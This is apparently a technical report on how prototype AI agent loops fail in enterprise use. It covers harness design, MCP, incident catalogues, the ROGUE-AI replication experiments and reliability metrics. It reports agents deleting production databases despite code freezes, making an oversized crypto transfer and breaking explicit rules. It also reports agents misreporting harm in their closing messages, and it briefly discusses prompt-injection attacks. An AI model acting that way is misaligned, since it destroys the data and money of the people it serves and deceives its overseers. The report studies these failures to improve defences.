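# Agentic loops in enterprise software: how prototype designs fail and what production systems need

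## How an agent loop works and what a prototype assumes

An agent loop is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until the task ends. The model only produces text. Ordinary software, called the harness, reads that text, carries out the requested action, such as a database query or a payment, and returns the result to the model. Programmers were the first to use such loops at scale, to write and repair code. Companies are now also trying them in customer support, sales and finance, where an action can move money or reach someone outside the company.

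A basic loop is short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents one in 18 lines of Python. The full program, including helper functions, has 1,471 lines and solved eight of ten small software-maintenance tasks. Commercial products are much larger. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, most of them for coding. Their size ranges from a core of roughly 100 lines to about 1.1 million lines, but all use variations of the same cycle. On a standard bug-fixing test, the smallest scored in the same range as much larger ones, though the agents used different models.

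Most of the extra code serves other purposes, such as safety, error recovery, plug-ins and user interfaces. Line counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because about three-fifths of the code in one product, OpenCode, is for desktop, web and other clients. Still, a loop can complete its tasks in a demonstration with almost none of the features that the extra code provides.

### The cycle

The harness first assembles a text called the context, which contains standing instructions (the agent's purpose and rules), the task, and a description of each tool. A tool is a function that the harness can run when the model's output calls for it. Each description gives the tool's name, a sentence on what it does, and its parameters.

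The harness sends the context to the model, which answers either with a plain message or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. A call to refund a customer might look like this:

```
{"tool": "issue_refund", "order": "4417", "amount": 80.00}
```

The harness runs the call, adds both the call and its result to the end of the context, and sends everything to the model again. In pseudocode:

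```
context = [instructions, tool_descriptions, task]
repeat up to MAX_STEPS times:
    reply = ask_model(context)
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply                      # the model has finished
    result = run_tool(reply.tool_call)    # side effects happen here
    append reply.tool_call to context
    append result to context
return "stopped: step limit reached"
```

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A message without a tool call also ends the cycle in Codex and returns control to the user.

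The model keeps no memory between passes. Its only record of earlier steps is the context, which the harness resends in full each time. If the context doesn't record that a refund went through, the model can't take the refund into account. Resending the context also makes the total amount of text sent grow roughly with the square of the number of steps, though providers cache the repeated part, which keeps the amount of computation closer to linear.

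The `run_tool` line is the only part of the pseudocode that interacts with the outside world, so every side effect happens there. A side effect is a lasting change that a tool call makes outside the model, such as issuing a refund or deleting a file. In *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, Alenezi (2026) treats the separation between the model and tool execution as the central architectural fact about agents. A model can only produce text that requests a refund, and whether the refund is issued depends on what the harness does with that text.

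### A refund in five steps

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop's support agent to report that an $80 kettle arrived broken. The case is typical. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, names customer support, including refunds, as one of two especially promising uses. The agent has five tools and, if all goes well, calls each once.

| Step | Tool call | Change outside the model | Can the shop reverse it? |
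|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the ticket | None | Nothing to reverse |
| 2 | Look up the order | None | Nothing to reverse |
| 3 | Refund $80 | Money goes to the customer | No, once the payment settles; getting it back takes a new transaction |
| 4 | Update the customer record | A stored value changes | Yes, if the old value still exists somewhere |
| 5 | Email the customer | A message reaches an inbox | No; a second email can correct it but not recall it |

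The loop makes six passes here. The first five each end in a tool call, and in the last the model reports that it has finished. The table includes two broad kinds of tool named in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*: data tools, which fetch information (steps 1 and 2), and action tools, which change or send something (steps 3 to 5). If the agent stops after step 2, the shop has lost nothing and can start over, but if it stops after step 3, the customer has the money, the record doesn't show it, and nobody has told the customer.

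*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one visible safeguard.

These figures are reassuring about the average agent, which is largely a coding agent. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where one task can involve reading and editing files repeatedly, while customer service made up a few percent at most. In the kettle case, by contrast, two calls out of five are irreversible. Even if irreversible calls were spread evenly across all work at 0.8%, about one in seven tasks of twenty calls would contain at least one. They surely aren't spread evenly, so some deployments make almost none and others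 make them all day.

### Chatbots and fixed workflows

A chatbot has no `run_tool` line, or uses one only to look things up. OpenAI's *Building agents* makes the same distinction, saying that a system that only answers questions hardly counts as an agent, while one that connects to other systems and takes action does. If a chatbot wrongly tells the customer that a refund is due, a person or another program still has to pay it. An agent that reaches the same wrong conclusion can pay the refund in the next step.

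An agent is harder to distinguish from a workflow, because both use models and tools. Schluntz and Zhang define a workflow as a system that follows paths a programmer wrote in code, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process. In a workflow for the kettle case, the program might read the ticket and have the model classify the complaint. It would then look up the order, check the purchase date against the returns policy, pay the refund and have the model draft the email. The model supplies only the classification and the draft, and the code fixes the order of the steps, so the refund cannot come before the lookup.

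In an agent loop, the model picks the order of the steps. It may skip the lookup or pay twice, but it can also handle a customer who mentions a second order or turns out to want a replacement, even if no one wrote a branch for that case. Alenezi describes production systems that increasingly combine a model that breaks the task down with fixed rules that control which tool calls go through.

### From Wikipedia lookups to payment systems

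The loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which tested a method of the same name on question answering, a text game and a simulated shopping site. Earlier methods had mostly made a model either reason without looking anything up or act without reasoning. ReAct, short for "reason" and "act", has the model write a thought, take an action, observe the result and then write another thought. For question answering, the model could only search Wikipedia, find a phrase on the page or finish with an answer. On the shopping site, it chose a product that met every requirement in 40% of attempts, compared with 30% when the same model acted without writing thoughts.

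The researchers pointed out that the models in those experiments could not really buy products or edit Wikipedia. The worst possible outcome was a wrong answer, and repeating a failed run took only more computing time.

Yao and colleagues wrote their tools by hand. Many harnesses now also get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in late 2024. A company wraps one of its systems, such as the order database, in a program called an MCP server. The harness requests a list of the server's tools, copies their descriptions into the context and sends the model's tool calls to the server as requests. In the version published in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request carries all the protocol information needed to handle it, so any copy of the server can respond.

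MCP's maintainers count nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, and Barbaste and colleagues found MCP support in eight of the eleven systems they examined. Claude's directory alone lists more than 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Giving a loop access to payments can therefore require mostly configuration, with little new code to write or review.

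The Model Context Protocol specification lets a model find and invoke tools on its own. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. A server can also label each tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with the outside world, which is close to a machine-readable version of the table above. A tool without labels is treated as the worst case on all four. But the labels are only hints, as the protocol's maintainers stressed in a March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Many servers leave them out, and a server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only.

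### What the prototype takes for granted

In this report, a prototype is an agent loop whose tool calls run with broad credentials and take effect immediately. It saves no state and keeps only a debugging log. It has the same structure as the 2022 experiments but uses live business systems instead of a Wikipedia search. It works in a demonstration because six usually undocumented conditions hold there.

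1. *Every call either succeeds or fails, and the harness learns which.* In the pseudocode `run_tool` always returns something, and no line deals with a call that never answers. In production a payment service can issue the refund and lose the connection before confirming it, which leaves the harness unable to tell whether the money has moved. Ambiguity can arise on the model's side as well. Barbaste and colleagues found that one agent, Pi, refuses to run any tool call from a reply that hit the length limit, because a call that breaks off midway can still look valid with part of its content missing.

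2. *The process runs from start to finish.* Valente's agent holds its history in working memory only, so each run begins empty. That costs little when the agent's sole output is a proposed change to some files, since the user can run it again. In production, machines restart in the middle of tasks, and a restart between steps 3 and 4 wipes out the agent's only trace of having paid.

3. *The credential fits the task.* A developer in a hurry lends the prototype a key that already works. Nothing in the loop compares a call with the ticket that prompted it, so `run_tool` will refund any order the key can reach. The harness may add less protection than its users suppose: Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers fall outside it and have to supply their own guardrails. In production, the key that refunds order 4417 can often refund every other order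 in the shop.

4. *Everything the agent reads is honest.* The customer's ticket enters the same context as the company's instructions. Model providers do tag passages with roles that indicate how much weight each should carry, yet the MCP maintainers concede that models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from ones an attacker has planted in a web page or an email. For the demonstration the developer wrote the ticket, and in production anyone who can reach the support desk can write one.

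5. *The model knows when to stop.* Yao and colleagues often saw their 2022 model repeat the same thoughts and actions without getting anywhere. Models have improved enormously since, and the builders of harnesses now differ on whether a limit is necessary at all. Google's Gemini CLI stops after 100 turns by default and Hermes, from Nous Research, after 90, while Pi has no limit on principle and OpenCode sets none unless the user asks for one. Stopping too soon is the opposite error. "I have issued the refund" is only text, and the loop accepts it as the end of the task whether or not a refund exists. (Hermes has a partial check for code, which sends the model back to work if it changed files without fresh evidence that they work.) In production there may be nobody at the keyboard to notice either mistake.

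6. *A debugging log is enough.* Valente's agent records its tool calls, the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) and a summary of each run, which is what a developer needs to find out why a run went wrong. The context is no substitute for a lasting record, because a harness may shorten it; Codex replaces a long conversation with a condensed version once it passes a set size. In production an auditor may ask, months later, who authorised the $80 and under which rule, and a list of calls and results doesn't contain the answer.

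## What the record of incidents shows

Public reports of agents deleting data, leaking it or sending money to the wrong place became much more common in 2026. They are the most direct evidence of what happens when the conditions a prototype relied on no longer hold. But news stories usually describe the damage in far more detail than how it happened, and some get the cause wrong.

### Two deletions

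In mid-October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, weeks before its premiere. According to the newspaper's sources, the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026) framed the claim as a question. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated it in the headline, but also reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and blamed "the human factor". TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the big problem was a backup that hadn't worked. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to cut the season again, and the launch has slipped to 2027.

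The scope of the denial is less clear. In *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, Landymore (2026) noted that Lindqvist's wording did not entirely rule out AI involvement. Five days later, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's investigation had found none. Outsiders would need the server's logs to determine whether AI was involved. Either way, a working backup would have made the lost material routine to restore.

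A better-documented deletion happened in July 2025, when a Replit coding agent wiped the production database of a company called SaaStr during a code freeze. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's message admitting the deletion: "I deleted the entire database without permission".

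The cause is still uncertain. The model may have made a mistake, the credentials may have been too broad, or the task may have been ambiguous, and each would need a different fix.

### Testing a reported cause

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations experimentally in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported incident offline in two versions, one with the hazard reported as the cause and a matched control that differs only in lacking it. Agents attempt the same task in both versions, and ordinary code then inspects the files, database rows or account balances to check whether harm occurred.

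In the Replit replication, the agent works in a sealed container and is told that a code freeze is in effect. A user reports that the search for executives in a demonstration app is broken. According to the project's notes, the test and production versions share one database. The test set-up recreates the table of executives in that database, so if the agent fixes the search and then runs the tests, as programmers normally do, it deletes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database, so running them does not affect the production records.

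The quantity of interest is the difference between two probabilities, which Wang and colleagues estimate separately for each model:

```
effect of the hazard = P(harm, hazard present) − P(harm, hazard removed)
```

The researchers controlled whether the hazard was present, so a difference in harm can't come from some other feature of the company or the task, as it could in a comparison of real deployments. Across all replications, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and in 1 of 549 control sessions. The hazard therefore raised the rate of harm by an estimated 17.7 percentage points.

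In the Replit case, the five models tested lost the production rows in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the shared database as a cause. But the results differed by model. GPT-5.6-luna kept every row in 60 further sessions. The researchers also ran the commercial products OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code three times each, and both asked for permission because of the freeze. Most of the losses must have come from the other models in the test, particularly Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

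Several checks guard against a rigged rebuild. A script that acts recklessly must trigger the harm in the version with the hazard but not in the control. Code compares the two versions' files, tools and prompts to verify that they differ only in the hazard. A model from a different vendor than the builder's goes through the task to see whether normal work reaches the hazard. The scenario may include details that increase the temptation, such as a deadline or an extra prohibition, only if the original report mentions them.

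Code has to check the outcome because agents often misreport it. Gemini 3.5 Flash's closing message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. A harness that treats the model's last message as proof of completion would have counted all of these sessions as successes. The Replit agent also misreported its actions, so its confession is no more reliable than a denial would be.

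### What the catalogue contains

The replications start from a catalogue of 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Wang and colleagues had models trace each report to the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 records, could not confirm 7 and found 2 that contradicted their sources, including the Swedish television deletion. They then dropped cases in which the agent's own choice of action hadn't caused the harm, which left 199 eligible incidents.

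Of the recorded incidents, 89 are attacks that security researchers demonstrated on finished products, 28 come from AI companies' own evaluations, and 10 are attack campaigns described in threat reports. Only 72 caused harm in ordinary use, and 62 of those had no attacker. Prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a document or message as an instruction, accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but just 2 of the 72 incidents that caused harm.

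The most common causes of the 72 incidents were a wrong target (23 incidents) and unchecked authority (21). A wrong target means that the agent acted on the wrong database, path, recipient, amount or unit. In the kettle case from the previous section, the agent would have made this error by refunding order 4471 instead of 4417. Unchecked authority means that the agent took a high-impact step that a normal business process would have capped or held for approval, such as issuing a refund of any size without sign-off. Agents exceeded the scope of their task in another 10 incidents and broke an explicit rule in 7.

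The order of the top two causes means little, because the labellers used "unchecked authority" only when nothing else fitted, and when another model labelled the same 72 incidents from scratch, it assigned the same cause in 55. The broad pattern is more reliable because the individual cases are so ordinary. Anthropic's Claude Code ran a command that removed DataTalks.Club's production systems. A Cursor coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Another agent was supposed to send a small sum in one cryptocurrency but transferred tokens worth about $441,000. An assistant built on OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails after its harness shortened the context and dropped the user's instruction to only suggest deletions.

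Data loss was the most frequent harm, occurring in 32 of the 72 cases. Coding agents are the largest group in the full catalogue, with 67 of 199 incidents, compared with 10 for payments and trading and 5 for customer-facing agents. The record therefore covers deleted databases much better than wrong refunds, and applying it to a support desk requires some extrapolation.

The catalogue lists 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026. Incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. By then more companies were running agents and more journalists were looking for stories about agents, so the increase is weak evidence of whether agents became more or less dependable.

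### How often five models repeated the harm

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran each of five models three times in every version.

| Model | Harmful sessions, hazard present | Harmful sessions, controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 1% or less |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% |

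The control figures look slightly better than they should because they pool the matched controls with easier ones that also remove whatever made the harmful action attractive. But the gap is far too wide for this pooling to explain, and these models rarely did damage on the tasks alone.

Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm, differences between root causes 18%, and differences between models only 2%. The choice of model still matters, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm nearly twice as often as GPT-5.6-luna. The model's share of the variance is small because the replications vary so widely. Every model did damage in 18 of them, no model did in 51, and only some models did in the other 39. A better model can therefore avoid one hazard, as some did with Replit's, but still cause harm when it meets a different one.

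One of the ten destructive scenarios caused harm every time with both commercial products, Codex CLI and Claude Code. It involved files stored in iCloud. When a Mac moves a file's contents to Apple's servers, it can leave an empty placeholder behind. An agent asked to reorganise a folder copied the placeholders, checked the copies, and deleted the originals. The check passed because the empty copies matched the empty placeholders. The other nine scenarios caused no harm in 54 sessions with these products, even though both ran unattended with their approval prompts switched off.

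Newer models also appear to make fewer of these mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same set, and it no longer deleted the iCloud files. It could not attempt the other 45 replications, mostly because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 incidents that the five models avoided, including the $441,000 transfer, which a small Llama model repeated.

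The tested models had become fairly good at ignoring hostile text, but not at detecting hazards in trusted tools. For every model, harm was more frequent in the replications without an attacker than in those where the agent met malicious instructions in text, although the rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were almost equal, at 29% and 28%. When the user had installed a malicious tool or package, harm occurred in 49% to 73% of sessions.

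### What lowered the harm

To find out why the agents went wrong, Wang and colleagues took the 7 to 11 replications in which each model had failed most reliably, changed one element and ran them again.

| Change to the scenario | Sessions with harm, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|
| No change | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool result | 83% to 98% |
| Rule restated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
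| Safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67% to 100% |
| Note stating the hazard as a bare fact | 58% to 82% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |

The most effective note in the Replit scenario said that the tests drop the production database. With notes of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. A neutral note of the same length did almost nothing, so interruption alone does not explain the effect. Restating the rule helped only a little. The rule, "Change nothing without permission," does not mention running tests, and the researchers think the models mostly failed to connect it with the step they were taking, rather than ignoring it.

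The researchers could write a precise warning because they had built the hazard. To use this in production, a company would first need software that detects the hazard, for example by comparing the database address in the test settings with that of the live site. The same software could also refuse to run the tests, and that refusal would not depend on how a model responds to a warning. Warnings are more useful where the action may be legitimate and a refusal would block real work.

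A more detailed experiment returned to 208 harmful sessions, cut each one at the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again five times under various single edits. In 118 sessions, at least one edit reduced the harm by half or more. In 94 of those, either the task had asked for the harmful step or nothing had drawn attention to the hazard beforehand. Only 14 of the 208 were rare slips, where the model usually chose a safe step when it tried again. Most of the others would probably have gone wrong again, so rerunning a task is a poor way to catch this sort of error.

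In 42 sessions, the model took the step even though the last tool result contained an explicit warning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash account for 37 of these sessions. For those two models, at least, having better information when they act is often not enough to prevent the mistake.

### How the defences compared

About half of the replications also ran with defences described in the original report or the vendor's fix. The results below are totals across all five models.

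| Kind of defence | Examples | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | A rule in the standing instructions, markers around outside text | 26 of 198 (13%) |
| Checks on tool calls | Lists of permitted actions, narrower credentials, spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) |
| Confirmation | A simulated user approves or refuses an action | 0 of 135 |
| Data-flow tracking | Software records where data came from and restricts where it may go | 0 of 141 |

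Instructions and labels worked well with some models and badly with others. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused 21 of the 26 harmful sessions in the first row, while GPT-5.6-luna caused none. A check outside the model also works when nothing in the context reveals the danger. For example, an approval can lapse if a tool's description changes. When Wang and colleagues adapted the attacks to a known defence, some of the harm returned, mainly where a check had matched the form of an action and the attacker could reword it.

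Each kind of defence faced a different mix of incidents, so these rows are not directly comparable. The two perfect scores also rest on few scenarios, since at three runs per model, 27 confirmation sessions amount to nine test conditions. The simulated user never got tired or clicked through a prompt without reading it. It approved only actions that the task had asked for, a standard that is strict when an agent oversteps its task but lenient when the task itself requests something harmful.

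Results from only one of the five models support the common claim that confirmation makes agents useless by stopping them too often. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. The researchers suspect that it waited at the prompt or that the simulated user refused a step the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, finished 78% of confirmed sessions and 51% of undefended ones. Asking a user surely didn't make it more capable, so the confirmed tasks were probably easier. If so, the drop for GPT-5.6-luna is, if anything, an underestimate, and the true effect on the other models is unknown.

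With the same model, 18 of 27 tasks finished under data-flow tracking, and 57 of 120 finished under checks on tool calls. Neither figure suggests that safety has to greatly reduce the number of tasks completed, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable.

### A larger registry and a study of bugs

ROGUE-AI is one team's selection of incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates, and required a supporting quotation for every record. A second reviewer, who could see the first curator's labels, then checked all 487 records. The authors' employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest they disclose.

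The registry separates real harm from demonstrated weaknesses, and the two come from almost entirely different sources. Real harm occurred in 5 of the 285 records from security disclosures and research demonstrations, and in 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a well-known security test for agents, and found that all of its 1,054 cases involve an attacker. A company that relied on that test alone would learn nothing about the kind of accident that happened at SaaStr.

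The two catalogues differ, however, in how much of the harm occurred without an attacker. The share was 62 of 72 cases (86%) in ROGUE-AI, and 34 of 81 (42%) among the registry's records in which a generative system acted and someone suffered real harm. Differences in scope probably explain much of the gap. ROGUE-AI excludes agents that did what a malicious owner wanted and counts attack campaigns from threat reports separately, while the registry covers more years and defines agent action more broadly. Accidents without an attacker are common in both, but whether they form the majority depends on each catalogue's inclusion criteria.

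For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 closed bug reports and merged code changes from 40 open-source projects for building or running agents, then analysed a sample of 385 by hand. They identified 34 types of fault. The most common root cause (28.0%) was a mismatch in data formats, where one component produced something that the next could not interpret. In one project, the program crashed because a function returned nothing where its caller expected a pair of values. The next most common causes were dependency drift (21.9%), in which an outside library changes and breaks the code that relies on it, and the difficulty of keeping an agent's state consistent over a long run (14.1%).

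Some of the faults closely match the weak points of a prototype. In one project, a faulty setting made the pipeline run several times, which duplicated its tool calls. Another project failed to stop when it should have, and a third suppressed the error from a database deletion. Most faults were far more ordinary, and the largest group, with 155, concerned installation, compatibility, error handling and other infrastructure. Incorrect tool calls accounted for 11. In a survey of 145 developers, 84% said the list covered the faults they had met, which suggests that it is realistic.

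The study counts defects that somebody reported and a maintainer could repair, often before they hurt anyone. It would seldom include errors such as a model picking the wrong database, because they leave no broken code to fix. Its percentages therefore cannot be compared with those from the incident catalogues to show that data formats endanger customers more than wrong targets do. The study does show that many failures in agent systems are conventional software failures, which a more capable model inside the loop would not prevent.

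### Why no failure rate follows

None of this tells a company how often its own agent will cause harm. For a given kind of hazard, that rate is a product of two quantities:

```
harm per task = P(task meets the hazard) × P(harm, given the hazard)
```

ROGUE-AI estimates how often an agent does damage once it meets a hazard. Its range of 18% to 33% comes from sessions built around a hazard that had already led at least one agent to go wrong. If one task in 20 involved such a hazard and a quarter of those went wrong, an agent would do damage about once in 80 tasks. If one task in 10,000 involved one, the rate would be about once in 40,000. No public source shows which rate is closer to the truth.

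Incident catalogues can't show how often agents fail, because nobody records how many tasks agents complete without trouble. The count of failures is also unreliable, because companies publish some and keep others quiet, and a deleted database is more likely to be reported than a duplicate refund. Searches also miss published cases. Wang, Xiao and colleagues drew 695 incidents from two public databases, then sampled 280 of the entries their search had passed over and found 23 more that belonged. At that rate, the entries they didn't sample would contain over 200 more.

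The registry's figures can mislead. Real harm appears in 54% of its records on fully autonomous agents and in 8% of those on agents that need approval, but this is weak evidence for approval because the second group has just 25 records. Of these, 23 are weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated without any harm, and the other two are a real attack and an accident that both did damage. One prolific research website can also shift the totals. Excluding the ten largest sources raises the overall share of records with real harm from 24% to 40%, which is why Kumar and colleagues warn against treating that share as a risk of deployment.

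The replications use synthetic data and mostly a single simple agent loop, so a commercial product with better safeguards might do better, and one with more tools might do worse. ROGUE-AI reports reproducing the harm in 89% of its 108 replications, but 39 of those successes came only with older models or after repairs to the scenario. The five main models reproduced 57, or 53%, in the original runs. Another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from scratch. The overall rate of harm was similar, but the two versions agreed on whether the incident recurred in only 6 of the 11, so the totals deserve more confidence than the result for any single incident.

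Twelve replications never reproduced the reported incident. Seven of these concerned deletions or cloud systems, and their reports left out most of the conversation that led up to the harmful command. In the other five, no model took the reported step. The original reports may still be accurate, because even 15 harmless sessions out of 15 are compatible with a true rate of harmful sessions of up to about 20%, and a replication that lacks a detail of the original setup can miss a real hazard.

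A company can better estimate its incident rate by counting completed tasks in its own logs and checking the outcomes in the systems the agent changed. Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls is large enough to provide a denominator, but its published figures cover reversibility and oversight and don't include how many calls did damage.

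## Reliability over many steps and repeated runs

A demonstration usually consists of a few runs on tasks that the developer picked. Even ten successes in a row on ordinary tasks would be weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails one time in four has about a 6% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. If that agent handled a thousand tickets a week, it would get about 250 of them wrong.

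Production is harder than a demonstration partly because many tasks are longer, which gives the agent more chances to go wrong, and partly because the agent faces the same kind of task every day and has to get it right every time.

### Errors across steps

Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability p, that errors are independent of one another, and that a single error ruins the task. The task then succeeds only if all n steps do, so the probabilities multiply:

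```
P(task succeeds) = p × p × ... × p = pⁿ
```

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 82% of 20-step tasks, and one that gets 95% right completes only 36%. To complete 99% of such tasks, an agent would have to get about 99.95% of its steps right.

These numbers make long tasks look almost hopeless, but the assumptions are too strict. Agents can correct some of their errors, for instance by searching again when a lookup returns the wrong customer. If c is the share of errors that the agent or its harness catches and corrects, the formula becomes:

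```
P(task succeeds) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ
```

Catching 80% of errors cuts the 99% agent's rate of uncorrected errors from 1% to 0.2% per step and raises its success rate over 20 steps from 82% to about 96%. The 95% agent's success rate rises from 36% to 82%. But the correction has to come in time. In the kettle case, looking up order 4471 instead of 4417 does no harm if the agent notices before step 3, but noticing after the refund has settled won't recover the money.

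Errors also cluster on particular tasks. Suppose one task in ten is confusing, and the agent gets 90% of steps right on those tasks and every step right on the others. Its average is still 99% per step, but it completes 91% of 20-step tasks, compared with 82% if errors were spread evenly. All the failures fall on the confusing tasks, where a second attempt would usually fail too. The pattern was similar in the ROGUE-AI experiments, where few of the harmful steps were rare slips.

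Published results allow a rough test of the formula. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks and used code to check the final state of the records. The table's predictions for the other four areas are based only on task length and the per-step success rate implied by the 14 models' average success on retail tasks.

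| Area | Actions per task | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 4.4 | (starting point) | 59% |
| Travel booking | 8.8 | 35% | 40% |
| Bank's internal support | 6.7 | 45% | 37% |
| Consulting firm's IT and HR | 5.8 | 50% | 36% |
| Car insurance | 4.7 | 57% | 33% |

The prediction is fairly accurate for travel and far off for insurance, where tasks are about as short as in retail but fail much more often. Li and colleagues suspect that models are more familiar with retail. The insurance agent also had to follow a rulebook more than twice as long. Task length affects the success rate, but a company can't estimate that rate from the number of steps alone.

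A production system also cannot assume that the model will catch 80% of its own errors. In about 80% of failed attempts, averaged across models, the main sign of trouble was that the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. The agent therefore failed to deal with many problems that were visible in its context.

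### Average success and consistency

Two agents can both succeed 90% of the time but fail in different ways. One might always succeed on nine kinds of task and always fail on the tenth, while the other fails 10% of the time on every kind. The first is much easier to use because the company can identify the tenth kind of task and give it to a person.

A single average can't separate these two agents, but repeated runs can. For one task with success probability p and independent runs, the chance that all k runs succeed is:

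```
P(all k runs succeed) = pᵏ
```

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each independent run, the chance that it succeeds on every run is 59% for five runs and 12% for twenty. Researchers call this measure pass^k, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces it to τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. A different measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which for the same agent exceeds 99.99% over five runs. Pass@k suits a programmer who can keep the one version that works and discard the rest, but it doesn't suit tasks like issuing refunds, where a company can't run the agent five times and keep only the best result.

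Outcome consistency measures how far a task's success rate lies from a coin toss, averaged over all tasks:

```
outcome consistency = mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²
```

A task with p = 0.9 scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0. A task that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails, so the measure is only useful alongside the average success rate. Of the two agents above, the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.64.

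In early results on τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs but completed only 25% of the tasks every time across eight runs, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026).

### Fifteen models and twelve measures

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICML, draws on engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power to define reliability more broadly. It groups twelve measures under four dimensions.

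| Dimension | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does a repeat run give the same result? | Five runs per task, comparing outcomes, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Does performance hold when conditions change? | Tool faults, altered data formats and five paraphrases of each instruction |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its success? | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
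| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | Another model, GPT-4o, reads the logs and grades violations |

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from March 2024 to May 2026. They attempted 165 research questions from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing and work with files. They also attempted airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

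Their main conclusion is that reliability has improved far less than accuracy. Across the 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The tracker's τ-bench pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 show which parts changed.

| Measure on the airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
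|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |

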